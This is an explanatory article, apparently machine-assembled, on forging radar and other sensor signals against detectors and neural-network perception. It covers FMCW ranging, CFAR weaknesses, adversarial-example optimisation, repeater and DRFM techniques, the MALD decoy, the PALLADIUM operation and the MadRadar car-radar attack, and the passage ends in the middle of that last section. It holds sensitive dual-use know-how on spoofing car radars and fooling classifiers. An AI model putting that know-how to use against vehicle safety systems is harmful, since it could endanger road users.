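# False radar returns and other forged sensor signals against AI perception

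## How a radar and a neural network decide that something is there

A radar sends out radio waves, and an object in their path reflects a small part of the signal back. From this reflection, called the return or echo, the radar calculates the object's distance, direction and approach speed. LiDAR does much the same with laser light. Both instruments infer objects from the signal they receive, so anyone who controls some of that signal can make them report an object that is not there, called a false target or ghost.

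Engineers distinguish spoofing from jamming. Jamming means sending energy at a sensor so that it cannot detect or measure real objects, whereas spoofing means sending a forged signal that the sensor registers as a genuine return. A radar operator can often tell that something is wrong during jamming, because noise fills the screen, but may see only an ordinary target when the radar is spoofed.

Military forces have forged radar returns for decades, and security researchers have more recently tried it on car sensors. The software behind the receiver is newer. Neural networks, which learn from examples rather than follow rules written by an engineer, now draw the box around a vehicle or name the type of object in a radar image. They also make errors that have nothing to do with radio. Following one return from the antenna to the decision helps distinguish these errors from those that arise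 in the radio signal.

### Distance, speed and direction

Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A return that arrives a time t after transmission has travelled to the object and back, so the distance to the object is d = ct/2. *Radar Fundamentals* (Showman, 2011), a tutorial from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, gives the rule of thumb that each microsecond of delay corresponds to 150 metres of distance.

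The same formula converts timing errors into distance errors. A forged return that arrives 20 nanoseconds late puts the false object 3 metres too far away, and one that arrives a microsecond late puts it 150 metres too far. An error of 150 metres matters little to a radar watching aircraft at 150 kilometres, but on a road, 3 metres can separate a car that is safely ahead from one that is about to be hit.

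Most car radars do not send short pulses. They are FMCW radars (frequency-modulated continuous-wave), which send chirps, signals whose frequency rises steadily, and find range by comparing the outgoing chirp with the incoming one. Suppose the frequency climbs at a slope S. While the return is on its way, for a time 2d/c, the outgoing chirp keeps climbing, so at the moment of arrival the two differ by

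f = 2Sd/c.

If the transmitted frequency rises by 30 MHz per microsecond and an object is 50 metres away, the echo returns after a third of a microsecond, and its frequency is 10 MHz below the one the radar is then transmitting. The radar multiplies the transmitted signal by the echo to get a tone at the difference frequency. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, then shows one peak for each distance at which something reflects.

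At that slope, an error of 20 nanoseconds shifts the tone by 0.6 MHz, and an error of a microsecond shifts it by 30 MHz. Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) note in *MadRadar*, an experiment on attacking car radars, that modern radars filter out every difference frequency above 10 to 20 MHz. In the example, that limits the radar to objects within 50 to 100 metres. The filter therefore removes a forged chirp that arrives a full microsecond late, so the radar detects nothing from it.

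Two objects must differ in range by at least c/2B for a radar to separate them, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the span of frequencies the radar uses. That distance is 150 metres for a bandwidth of 1 MHz and about 4 centimetres for the 4 GHz available to the newest car radars.

A car radar measures speed from the Doppler shift, the change in a return's frequency when the object moves towards or away from the radar. Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026), in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, explain that the shift within a single chirp is too small to be useful. The radar therefore compares the phase of the return (where in its cycle the wave stands) from one chirp to the next. If a car closes at 30 metres a second and chirps start 20 microseconds apart, the car moves 0.6 millimetres between chirps and the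 round trip shortens by 1.2 millimetres. At 77 GHz the wavelength is only 3.9 millimetres, so the phase turns by about 110 degrees, which is easy to measure. The speed is v = φλ/(4πT), where φ is the phase change, λ the wavelength and T the time between chirps. A second Fourier transform, taken across the chirps of one frame (commonly 256 of them), sorts the returns at each distance by speed, producing a grid called the range-Doppler map.

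To measure direction, the radar needs several receiving antennas. A wave that comes in from the side reaches one antenna slightly before its neighbour, and for antennas a distance l apart the phase differs by 2πl·sin θ/λ, where θ is the angle of arrival and λ is the wavelength. *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that height is measured the same way, with at least two antennas one above the other. Direction is difficult to forge because a transmitter can control the delay and phase of its signal, but the signal still comes from wherever the transmitter stands. Of the earlier attacks that Hunt and colleagues review, several forged range, two also forged speed, and one also forged the angle.

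The forger does have an advantage in signal strength. A radar's signal spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back, so the power of a return falls with the fourth power of distance. Doubling the range cuts it by 12 decibels, a factor of sixteen, according to Showman. The power also depends on the object's radar cross-section, an area that measures how strongly it reflects. Showman's table lists a thousandth of a square metre or less for a sparrow and between 40 and 100 square metres for a Boeing 747. A signal transmitted from the object's position travels only one way, so its power falls with the square of distance. A small repeater, a device that receives a radar's signal, alters it and sends it back, can therefore look as large as an airliner.

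### Picking a return out of the noise

A radar receives echoes from objects of interest mixed with echoes from the ground and rain, other people's transmissions, deliberate interference and heat noise from the receiver's own electronics. A pulsed radar deals with this by using a matched filter, which slides a copy of the transmitted signal along the received one and adds up the agreement at each position. *Introduction to Radar Systems*, a lecture course from MIT Lincoln Laboratory (O'Donnell, 2002), shows the arithmetic for a pulse of three equal samples. As the copy moves across the echo, the output goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, peaking where the two line up.

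A cleverer pulse gives a sharper peak. Showman works through one with seven parts of differing sign, + + + − − + −. When the copy lines up exactly, all seven products are positive and the sum is 7. At every other position the products nearly cancel and the sum is 0 or −1. No linear filter does better at lifting a known signal out of random noise. (An FMCW radar gets much the same benefit from multiplying the two chirps and taking the Fourier transform.)

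This is also the opening for spoofing. The filter measures resemblance to the transmitted signal, and a good copy from a stranger's transmitter resembles it as well as an echo does. The formal statement of radar detection has the same gap. TU Berlin's *Detection Theory for Radar* frames it as a choice, cell by cell, between two hypotheses:

H₀: r = w (noise only)
H₁: r = αs + w (noise plus a scaled copy of the signal)

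Textbooks label the hypothesis H₁ "target present", but the mathematics concerns a waveform. Inferring that an object is present from a copy of the radar's signal requires assuming that only an object could have sent the copy, and the test does not check this assumption.

The radar chooses between the hypotheses by comparing the signal with a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets it detect weaker objects, but noise then crosses the threshold more often. By Showman's figures, a steady target in ordinary receiver noise has a 90 per cent chance of detection, with one false alarm in a million tests, if its signal is 13.2 decibels above the noise. At that false-alarm rate, a map of 256 by 256 cells renewed twenty times a second involves about 1.3 million tests a second and so produces more than one false alarm a second, on average, from noise alone. A radar's later stages therefore have to cope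 with false detections even when nobody is attacking.

The noise level also changes from place to place, so a fixed threshold would not work. A CFAR (constant false alarm rate) detector sets a threshold for each cell from its neighbours. It skips the cells immediately next to the one under test, called guard cells, in case the object's echo spills into them. It then averages the power in a window of cells beyond them and multiplies that average by a constant. If the window holds N cells of ordinary receiver noise, the constant for a false alarm probability P is N(P^(−1/N) − 1). For sixteen cells and a false alarm probability of one in a million, the constant is about 22, so the cell under test must have about 22 times the window's average power to count as a detection.

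O'Donnell notes a known weakness of the method, which is that nearby targets raise the threshold and suppress detection. If one of the sixteen neighbouring cells contains a car whose return is a hundred times stronger than the noise, the average rises from 1 to about 7, and the threshold from 22 to about 158. An equally strong car in the cell under test then fails the test. Each car sits in the other's window, so the detector can miss both. Sharp edges cause the opposite problem. Where a rain cloud begins, part of the window still covers clear air, so the average is too low and false alarms multiply. An attacker can therefore add energy to create a detection in one cell of a CFAR detector and to erase a real one in another.

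The signals that pass the threshold form a scatter of points, several for each car. Software then groups them, commonly with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points in dense neighbourhoods and discards isolated ones as noise. *Analysis of Processing Pipelines for Indoor Human Tracking using FMCW radar* (2024) recommends it for radar because it handles irregularly shaped clusters and identifies stray points by itself. Engert and colleagues run detection and clustering twice to remove the remaining clutter. The surviving points, each with a position, a speed and a strength, make up the point cloud.

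A tracker then links detections from frame to frame. It predicts where each known object should be in the next frame, assigns new detections to the predictions (data association) and corrects its estimate. A track is a series of detections that the software attributes to one moving object. *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving* (2019) describes tracking as the last stage of the radar's own processing, which outputs smoothed positions and velocities of the surrounding objects.

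Fooling a tracker is harder than fooling a detector, because the forged measurements must agree with one another over time. If a radar records twenty frames a second, a false car whose Doppler shift indicates an approach at 20 metres a second must appear one metre closer in each frame, or its position will contradict its speed. Hunt and colleagues require the spoofed object's position in their attack to change from frame to frame in keeping with its spoofed speed, because otherwise the deception will not carry over into tracking and prediction.

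### Where the learned model comes in

None of the steps so far use AI. Fourier transforms, thresholds and DBSCAN follow fixed rules, and they usually determine which data the neural network receives. The network cannot recover a car that the CFAR detector discarded, and it receives a forged point in the same format as a real one.

The system that Engert and colleagues describe clearly separates signal processing from the neural network. Signal processing turns the raw measurement into a point cloud. The network, which other researchers first designed for LiDAR, takes a bird's-eye view of the cloud and outputs a box for each vehicle, with its position, length, width, heading and speed. It uses one frame and no tracking. This choice makes sense because the system is meant to prepare a car for a crash, and an object that appears suddenly at close range leaves no time to establish a reliable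 track. But without tracking, the system can't check an object across frames, so a false object would only need to look right in a single frame.

Learned models have two other main uses in radar. Automatic target recognition (ATR) identifies objects, often in images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from returns collected along a flight path. An analyst may act directly on the network's output. Other networks recognise jamming. They take in the received signal, usually as a picture of frequency against time, and identify the type of interference so that the radar can select a response. The abstract of IEEE AESS's *Adversarial Machine Learning for Radar*, a lecture for radar engineers, states that many developers of such recognition models lack a deep understanding of how objects appear to radar, and that their models are unreliable as a result. The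 abstract gives no data for this expert opinion, but the opinion is consistent with the order of the processing, since a network trained on the end product need not reflect the physics that produced it.

### False measurements and fooled models

An attacker can target the measurement or the model. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on radio sensing, lists these as separate threats, signal forgery and adversarial machine learning. They can be distinguished by considering whether the error would remain if the neural network always interpreted its input correctly. If the attacker has forged a return with the right delay, the right phase and a believable strength, even this perfect network would report a car, because the data match what a real car would produce. If the error would disappear with the perfect network, the fault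 lies in the original model.

Engert and colleagues add a physics-based check to their detector. For each box the network proposes, the check computes what returns a vehicle there should produce (which sides are visible, how strongly they reflect, how the spinning wheels spread the Doppler shifts) and compares them with the measured points. On 1,192 real radar frames, this improved the heading estimate by about 19 per cent. The check catches a network output that contradicts the measurement, but if the measurement is forged, the check compares the output with false data. A crude forgery might still fail the check, since a single point cannot reproduce the Doppler spread of spinning wheels, but the experiment measured heading errors and did not test attacks.

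An input that an attacker alters on purpose so that a learned model gives a wrong answer is an adversarial example. The standard way to find one is to solve an optimisation problem. Let x be the original input, say an image, and P(y|x) the probability that the model assigns to the label y. The attacker picks a false label y\* and looks for the altered input x′ that

maximises log P(y\*|x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ < ε.

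The first part pushes the model towards the false label. The condition keeps some measure of the change below a limit ε, so that a person would still see the original. In practice, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the probability of the false label. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in that direction and repeats the process. Together, these invisible changes can alter the model's answer.

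The calculation assumes that the altered input reaches the model exactly as the attacker made it. Outside a computer it does not. A camera moves, the light changes, the sensor adds noise, and early adversarial examples often stopped working after such small disturbances. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, brought the disturbances into the problem. They describe the likely distortions as a distribution T, from which they draw transformations t, and look for the x′ that maximises

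E[log P(y\*|t(x′))] − λ·E[d(t(x′), t(x))],

where E is the average over draws from T. The first term rewards changes that work under most distortions. The second charges, at a price λ, for how different the altered object looks after the same distortions. At each step the computer draws a fresh handful of viewpoints and lighting conditions and follows the average gradient. The method bears the name expectation over transformation, and it has a cost: the wider the range of distortions, the larger and more visible the change usually has to be.

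Researchers 3D-printed a toy turtle with a pattern on its shell computed to make an image classifier label it a rifle, then photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. It labelled a baseball with a pattern for "espresso" as espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. So these patterns can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. But two objects are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and the researchers had full access to the classifier while computing the patterns.

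The method is harder to apply to radar than to camera images. A painter can reproduce a computed pattern on a shell almost exactly. A radar attacker controls a reflector or a transmitted waveform, and the resulting signal passes through the mixer, the Fourier transforms and the CFAR threshold before it reaches the network. Many point clouds that would fool the network are physically impossible to produce. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the same obstacle in computer security, where methods from continuous data such as images produce alterations that could not exist in real network traffic or programs.

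An attack's chance of success also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, while a black-box attack assumes little or none, except perhaps the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. An attacker without access to the target can train a substitute model and compute adversarial examples on it, which may also work on the target. This is called transfer. It happens often enough to matter, and one explanation is that models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between categories. White-box results are useful as a worst case, but they are a poor estimate of what an outsider could do.

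Hunt and colleagues call their radar attack black-box because the attacker does not know the radar's settings, such as the slope and timing of its chirps. The term does not refer to a neural network here.

Real attackers may not use optimisation at all. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the system had marked uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. Defenders can make a model more robust to optimised examples by training it on correctly labelled ones, but this usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Such training does little against a well-forged return, because the error isn't in the model.

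### Four stages of a deception

Between a forged signal and its consequences lie four decisions, and an attack can succeed at one and fail at the next.

| Stage | What decides | What would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Signal accepted | Antenna, mixer, filters | A peak at the intended range and speed in the radar's own data |
| Object detected | CFAR detector, clustering | A point or cluster where there is no object |
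| Object classified or tracked | Neural network, tracker | A false label or box, or a track that lasts over several frames |
| Action taken | Control software or a person | A car that brakes, a crew that fires |

A false peak on a range-Doppler map shows that an attack has passed the first stage. Whether a car would brake depends on the tracker, any other sensors and how the maker has programmed the brakes. Not every attack starts at the top of the table. A repeater must first get its signal past the receiver. A simulation often inserts the forged signal behind the antenna, and so assumes that the receiver would accept it. An adversarial example that a researcher writes straight into a data file starts at the third stage, and it doesn't show whether any physical signal could have produced that file.

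## A decoy that imitates aircraft: the MALD and its predecessors

The ADM-160 MALD (Miniature Air-Launched Decoy) is a small American jet-powered missile that flies ahead of an air attack so that enemy air defences will track it and shoot at it. It is 2.8 metres long and weighs about 127 kilograms, but it carries a repeater that makes its radar return look like that of a fighter or a bomber. The radar correctly detects an object and measures its position and speed, but the forged return misrepresents the object's size and type.

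Navies and intelligence agencies were building repeaters decades before the MALD flew, and most of the physics has stayed the same.

### Storing, delaying and returning a pulse

A repeater picks up the radar's pulse, stores it and transmits a copy. Delaying the copy makes the false target look farther away, shifting the copy's frequency gives the target an apparent speed, and amplifying the copy makes the target look larger.

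To make several false targets, the repeater sends a sum of delayed copies:

x[n] = Σᵢ Aᵢ · s[n − tᵢ] · exp(jφᵢ)

Here s is the stored pulse as a series of samples, n counts the samples, and false target i has a strength Aᵢ, a delay tᵢ and a phase φᵢ. If φᵢ is the same on every pulse, the copy adds no apparent speed. If φᵢ advances by a fixed amount from pulse to pulse, the radar measures the advance as a Doppler shift. To appear to approach a 10 GHz radar at 250 metres a second, a false aircraft needs a shift of about 16.7 kHz and a delay that shrinks at a matching rate, as with the false car in the previous section.

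The copy has a large advantage over noise in the matched filter. With the seven-part pulse from the previous section, a copy that lines up exactly gives a sum of 7. Seven samples of noise of the same average power have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about √7, or 2.6. The copy therefore comes out with seven times the power of the noise. With a pulse of 1,000 samples, a noise jammer would need 1,000 times the copy's power to reach the same height in that cell. The copy's advantage grows further when the radar combines many pulses, provided that the copy's phase advances steadily. If the phase jumped at random, the copy's power would scatter over all speeds. For this reason, the criterion in Emsopedia, an online encyclopaedia of electronic warfare, is that a false target's power after signal processing should at least equal that of the real aircraft's echo.

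The matched filter is linear, so ten copies give ten peaks. Engineers call a large number of such copies dense false targets. Copies that overlap in time have to share the transmitter's power. Close neighbours also raise each other's thresholds in a CFAR detector, as the two cars did in the earlier example, so tightly packed ghosts can hide one another and a real aircraft of similar strength among them. Packing the copies closely therefore turns a crowd of false targets into jamming, at least against a detector that averages the neighbouring cells.

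Delay alone can't put a ghost just anywhere. If the repeater is at distance R and holds the pulse for a time τ, the radar places the ghost at

R + cτ/2,

which is never less than R, since the copy can't leave before the pulse has arrived. To put a ghost in front of itself, the repeater must transmit early, and for that it has to know when the next pulse will come and what it will look like. Many radars send identical pulses at regular intervals. Emsopedia describes jammers that follow the interval over time and predict the next pulse. A copy that leaves 100 microseconds before the pulse reaches the repeater appears 15 kilometres nearer than the repeater. A radar that varies its timing or waveform unpredictably prevents this, and the ghosts fall back behind the repeater.

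The ghost also stays on the line from the radar through the repeater, because the signal arrives from the repeater's direction. A repeater on a flying decoy has neither problem, because the decoy flies to wherever the false aircraft should be.

### Ghosts at sea and over Cuba

In 1959 the US Navy adapted an airborne repeater into the shipboard AN/ULQ-6, to protect destroyers and frigates against Soviet anti-ship missiles. It amplified the incoming radar signal so much that a destroyer sent back a return as strong as an aircraft carrier's. Many commanders reportedly thought that switching it on made an attack more likely. Their concern was plausible, since a missile that steers for the largest echo would then steer for the destroyer.

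A version from the late 1960s added range gate pull-off, which makes a radar lose track of its target. A radar that has locked onto a target processes only signals that arrive within a short window, called the range gate, around the predicted time of the next echo. A two-microsecond gate covers 300 metres. The repeater first retransmits each pulse immediately, so that its stronger copy overlaps the real echo. It then increases the delay slightly with each pulse, and the gate follows the stronger signal away from the aircraft. Once the real echo is outside the gate, the repeater can stop transmitting, leaving the radar with no target to track. Against a radar that tracks by Doppler shift, the repeater gradually changes the copy's frequency instead of its delay.

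British engineers had found this weakness by accident during the Second World War, when they tested a night-fighter radar that followed aircraft automatically. The radar locked onto falling strips of foil every time and lost the aircraft, although the engineers had expected it to ignore the foil because foil slows down quickly after release.

A radar can defend against pull-off by tracking only the front edge of the incoming signal, because the real echo always arrives before a delayed copy. A repeater that predicts the pulses can defeat this defence by covering the front edge with noise or by sending copies on both sides of the real echo.

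Poteat (2014), in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, gives the best first-hand account of false aircraft, which he helped create for PALLADIUM, a CIA project of the early 1960s. The agency was developing a spy plane, the OXCART, that was supposed to escape Soviet radar, and it needed to know how small an echo Soviet radars and their crews could detect. Poteat recalls proposing to test this by injecting false aircraft of known size. The equipment received the radar's signal, passed it through a variable-length delay line and sent it back. Smoothly changing the length made the false aircraft appear to move. Aircraft had already measured the radars' power and coverage precisely, so the team could calculate how strong a signal would imitate an aircraft of a given radar cross-section. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, listened to the Soviet air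 defence network to learn which false aircraft the operators reported.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the team worked from a destroyer off Cuba, with its antenna just above the horizon as seen from the radars near Havana. The ghost imitated an American fighter about to cross the coast. A submarine in Havana Bay was to surface and release metal spheres of different sizes, hung from balloons, into the ghost's path. The team expected the Soviet crews to switch on the radars of their SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles, and the smallest sphere the crews reported would show how sensitive the radar was. Poteat remembers that it took some coordination to keep the destroyer, the submarine and the ghost in one line, as the physics requires. He mentions only the delay line, which by itself could not have brought the ghost closer to Havana than the destroyer, and he doesn't explain how the ghost was to reach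 spheres released in the bay.

Cuban fighters took off to intercept the false aircraft, and the team kept it just ahead of them. When the NSA's linguists heard a pilot tell his controllers that he had the intruder in sight and was about to fire, an engineer switched off the false signal.

PALLADIUM passed all four stages of a deception, over the air and against an opponent who was not cooperating. The signal got through the receiver, the radar tracked it, the crews reported it and the air force sent fighters. The pilot even reported seeing the nonexistent aircraft, presumably because his controllers had told him where to look. This account comes from a participant's memoir, published about fifty years later, and its details rest largely on his memory. But the CIA acted on the project's findings and concluded, contrary to its hopes, that Soviet radars would track the OXCART as soon as the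 plane came over the horizon.

The delay line in PALLADIUM was analogue. Analogue memories that keep a signal circulating add noise and distortion on each pass, so they can't hold it for long. Digital radio frequency memory, or DRFM, samples the incoming signal and stores it as numbers. The earliest known description dates from 1975. A stored copy doesn't fade, and the device can send it as often as needed, with a different delay, strength and phase each time. This lets the hardware produce the sum of copies described above. Engineers also use DRFM to test new radars on the ground, feeding them simulated targets instead of paying for expensive flights.

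### Making a small missile look like a bomber

The idea of a flying radar decoy dates from the 1950s. From 1960, American B-52 bombers carried the Quail, a jet-powered decoy almost four metres long. The MALD began as a cheaper and smaller successor. According to GlobalSecurity's *ADM-160 Miniature Air-Launched Decoy (MALD)*, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA gave Teledyne Ryan the contract in November 1996, and Northrop Grumman supplied the decoy electronics. The MALD first flew in January 1999. The US Air Force cancelled this version in 2002 because its range and endurance were too short. In 2003 it chose Raytheon to build a larger one, and deliveries began in 2009. A later version, the MALD-J, can jam radars as well as imitate aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy (MALD)* gives the planned total as 3,000, of which 2,400 are jammers.

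Official statements describe the intended effect but not how it is achieved. Raytheon's *Miniature Air Launched Decoy (MALD®) & Future Concepts* (2010), a slide deck cleared for public release, describes a decoy that deceives air defences by duplicating the flight profiles and signatures of American and allied aircraft. According to *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, the original version's payload, the Signature Augmentation Subsystem, contained "active radar enhancers" for a range of frequencies.

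Most press descriptions of the MALD's internals come from another company's patent. BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* acknowledges that the payload's design is classified and then explains it through Boeing's patent, *Radio frequency signature augmentation system*. The two designs may well be similar. Boeing did have an interest in the field, and an undated FlightGlobal report says Boeing's John Andrews told a conference that the company's own MALD would imitate a fighter the size of an F-16. The patent is good evidence of what a convincing imitation requires, but because Boeing did not win the contract, it is weak evidence of what the MALD contains.

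According to Boeing, simple decoys such as metal reflectors and basic repeaters send back a steady signal from a single point. That is good enough for training crews, but it makes the target easier for a missile to follow than a real aircraft. Boeing also states that advanced weapon systems can reject existing decoys because the decoys' signatures don't match a real aircraft's closely enough. A real aircraft is long, has rotating engine parts and reflects from many places at once, and a repeater has to reproduce each of these effects.

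The average strength of the echo is the easiest feature to reproduce. If the repeater amplifies the incoming signal by a constant factor, its return falls with the fourth power of distance, as an aircraft's echo does. This holds until the decoy gets so close that its amplifier reaches full power. After that, halving the distance makes a real echo sixteen times stronger but the decoy's only four times stronger, so the false bomber seems to shrink as it approaches.

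A radar with a bandwidth of 10 MHz separates objects 15 metres apart. A B-52, about 48 metres long, spreads over three or four range cells when it flies straight towards the radar, whereas a MALD fits into one. To imitate the bomber's length, the repeater can fill the other cells by sending several copies of the signal spread over about a third of a microsecond, one for each section of the imaginary aircraft. Boeing makes the sections short enough that the radar registers one continuous, varying return. *Electronic augmentation of radar targets*, another American patent, describes the same operation: delaying the signal by several different amounts, modulating each copy and adding the copies together before retransmission. The formula for several false targets therefore also describes one large target if the delays are close enough together.

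When a radar wave enters a jet engine, the compressor blades chop the echo at a regular rate, which adds frequencies on either side of the main echo. If the compressor has 30 blades and turns 100 times a second, a blade passes a given point 3,000 times a second, and the extra frequencies appear 3 kHz from the main echo, then 6 kHz, and so on. For a radar at 10 GHz, a shift of 3 kHz corresponds to a speed difference of 45 metres a second, so the engine produces faint extra echoes that appear to move faster or slower than the aircraft. Boeing proposes to reproduce this pattern from a stored waveform, which can be calculated or recorded from the real aircraft.

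The echo must also fluctuate in strength, because reflections from an aircraft's nose, wings and tail reinforce or cancel each other depending on their distances from the radar. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, two equal reflections go from fully reinforcing each other to cancelling out when one reflecting point moves 7.5 millimetres relative to the other along the line of sight. Vibration alone can cause that much movement. The same interference makes the apparent direction of a large aircraft wander, an effect called glint. Boeing varies the strength of the copy to imitate the fluctuation and transmits from separate antennas to imitate the glint.

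All of these effects depend on the angle from which the radar observes the aircraft. A bomber's echo spreads over the length of the aircraft from the front and over the wingspan from the side. The engine blades may be visible from ahead and hidden from the side. Boeing's repeater therefore works out where the radar signal comes from and looks up the matching set of values. It needs measurements or a good model of the imitated aircraft from every relevant angle, so the quality of the imitation depends on data collected before the flight. A repeater can only add to the decoy's own echo, so it can't imitate a stealth aircraft that reflects less than the decoy does.

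### What the war in Ukraine shows about decoys

The MALD's first known use in combat came to light in May 2023, when people found parts of one in Russian-occupied Luhansk after a Ukrainian strike. A label suggested it was the version without a jammer. In December 2023 someone photographed another wreck, reportedly in the Kherson region, where the decoy had flown in support of Storm Shadow cruise missiles. In August 2025 the Ukrainian Air Force released a video of Su-27 fighters carrying MALDs, in which pilots said the decoys draw most of the air defence fire. The United States has not officially announced the deliveries, according to Soha's *Mỹ nối lại sản xuất hàng loạt tên lửa ADM-160 MALD*, a Vietnamese news report.

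The wrecks prove that Ukraine launched MALDs at defended targets. It is harder to establish whether Russian crews took them for aircraft. Crews may have shot down a decoy simply because it was an unidentified object flying towards something valuable. That would still use up a missile, but it wouldn't show that the decoy had passed for an aircraft. The published results of American flight tests don't settle the question, because they cover the number of successful flights and the requirements met.

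Russia's decoys suggest that a crude signature is often enough. An essay in War on the Rocks by a veteran of the fighting around Pokrovsk describes the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, unarmed drones that Russia has sent along with its armed ones since 2024. Each contains a Luneburg lens, a passive reflector that sends radar waves back towards their source. This makes them look enough like an armed Shahed drone for Ukraine to treat them as a threat. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. According to press reports cited in the essay, decoys made up half of some swarms. The lens produces the steady, pointlike echo that Boeing considers inadequate, but a Shahed is small, so there is little length to imitate, and the Gerbera has a real spinning propeller.

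A MALD is much more expensive, at about $322,000 in 2015, and it imitates something much more valuable. Demand has grown, and several outlets reported in 2026 that production had resumed. BGR attributed the restart to the wars in Ukraine and Iran. But in *A new day dawns for the MALD® decoy* (2026), published in July, Raytheon says only that it is "preparing" a restart. It says it could begin shipping within two years of a contract award, but names no contract. It also says that its tooling in Tucson is ready, that it hopes to open a second line in Europe, and that the current version meets all the requirements NATO recently set out for an air-launched decoy. These are a manufacturer's claims in support of a sale, although a buyer could at least hold it to the delivery time.

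### Mockingbird imitates the transmitter

Military forces also use receivers that, unlike radar, transmit nothing. They detect an opponent's radars, radios and drone links and identify them by the frequencies and patterns of their signals. Deceiving such a receiver requires imitating the transmitter, as American pilots did over North Vietnam. War on the Rocks' *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum* recounts that in Operation Bolo, F-4 fighters carried the jamming pods of the less agile F-105 and copied its radio chatter. The North Vietnamese flew up to attack what they thought were easy targets and lost seven aircraft, while the Americans lost none.

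Mockingbird, which the Ukrainian company Clarum Electronic Systems presented in late 2026, belongs to this tradition. According to TechRadar's *'Make them see what isn't there'*, it records radio signals between 30 MHz and 40 GHz, stores them in a library and replays them, so that a backpack or a drone can imitate the transmissions of a radar, a command post or a column of armoured vehicles. The functions described would put false entries on the map of a service that listens for enemy radio signals. TechRadar writes of flooding enemy radar screens with phantom targets, but a radar discards signals that don't match its own pulse, so a recording of some other radar would at most cause interference and would not create a target.

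The range of up to 100 kilometres is probably the distance at which a receiver can pick up the signal. Receivers that find a transmitter by comparing directions would locate the false command post wherever the Mockingbird stands. Clarum says that it has tested the system in combat and reproduced one type of radar and several kinds of drone signal. It has not named the radar or said where the tests took place, and it has published no independent measurements. Its argument for the product is still plausible. It says that experienced Russian drone operators recognise decoys that emit no radio signals and don't waste ammunition on them.

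### Would a learned classifier notice?

The engine pattern described above is an example of micro-Doppler, the small frequency shifts that moving parts add to an object's main Doppler shift. Propellers, helicopter rotors and compressor blades each produce a different pattern. A neural network trained on plots of frequency against time can learn to distinguish them, which could expose a crude decoy. A glider carrying a simple reflector would show no moving parts, and a small jet carrying a basic repeater would return a signal as strong as a bomber's but with a small engine's pattern, or none.

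How much of this reaches the network depends on the radar. To measure a pattern that extends 3 kHz to either side of the main echo, a radar has to send at least 6,000 pulses a second. A long-range warning radar may send only a few hundred, because it must wait for distant echoes before it transmits again. The engine's frequencies then fold over one another, and training the network can't separate them. A decoy might therefore pass as a bomber on the warning radar and fail on the faster-pulsing radar that guides the missile, though by then it has already caused the defenders to switch that radar on.

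A good repeater is harder to catch. If it replays a recording of a real engine with the right length and fluctuation, even the perfect network imagined in the previous section would report an aircraft, because the measurement itself is false. Waveforms computed to exploit a network's own errors are a separate method. The best chance of exposing such a decoy is probably to check whether the echo grows as it should at close range, or whether two radars at different angles receive signatures that fit the same aircraft. A programmer can write these tests as fixed rules, and a network can learn them if its training data include decoys. A network trained only on genuine aircraft has no label for a decoy and may choose the most similar aircraft type.

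The War on the Rocks essay argues that military deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing and classification, as well as the enemy commander. Its author founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He saw Russian soldiers react to a fake radio call, but he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a new signature to work for a short time, until the opponent has collected confirmed examples and retrained its classifiers. He calls this a hypothesis too, since outsiders cannot observe the classifiers' outputs.

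If he is right, the MALD may already be losing its usefulness in Ukraine. Russia has had wreckage of the decoy since 2023, and its radars have presumably recorded the decoy's signals in flight. But the MALD is programmable, and if its signatures changed, Russia would have to start collecting them again.

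## A phantom car on an unknown radar: the MadRadar experiment

MadRadar is a system that engineers at Duke University built to make a car radar report vehicles that don't exist and miss real ones. It works without advance knowledge of the radar's settings. Hunt and colleagues presented it in 2024 at NDSS, a computer security conference. They tested it in a simulation of 77 GHz car radars and on a 1.5 GHz physical prototype, which was much less accurate.

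The dangerous place for a phantom car is often between the victim and the attacker, where a repeater that only copies the radar's signal can't put it. Suppose an attacker drives 60 metres ahead of the victim and wants a phantom car to appear 40 metres ahead of the victim. A real echo from 40 metres would return 267 nanoseconds after the chirp began. The attacker's signal takes 200 nanoseconds to travel 60 metres, so it has to leave 67 nanoseconds after the chirp began, which is 133 nanoseconds before the chirp reaches the attacker. The attacker therefore has to predict the chirp and generate it.

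### What earlier attackers had to know

Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, forged distance and speed together by controlling the delay and phase of each chirp. They say an earlier attack on the radar of a Lincoln test car forged speed only by changing the distance from one measurement to the next. A radar can detect this kind of forgery by comparing the change in distance with the Doppler shift.

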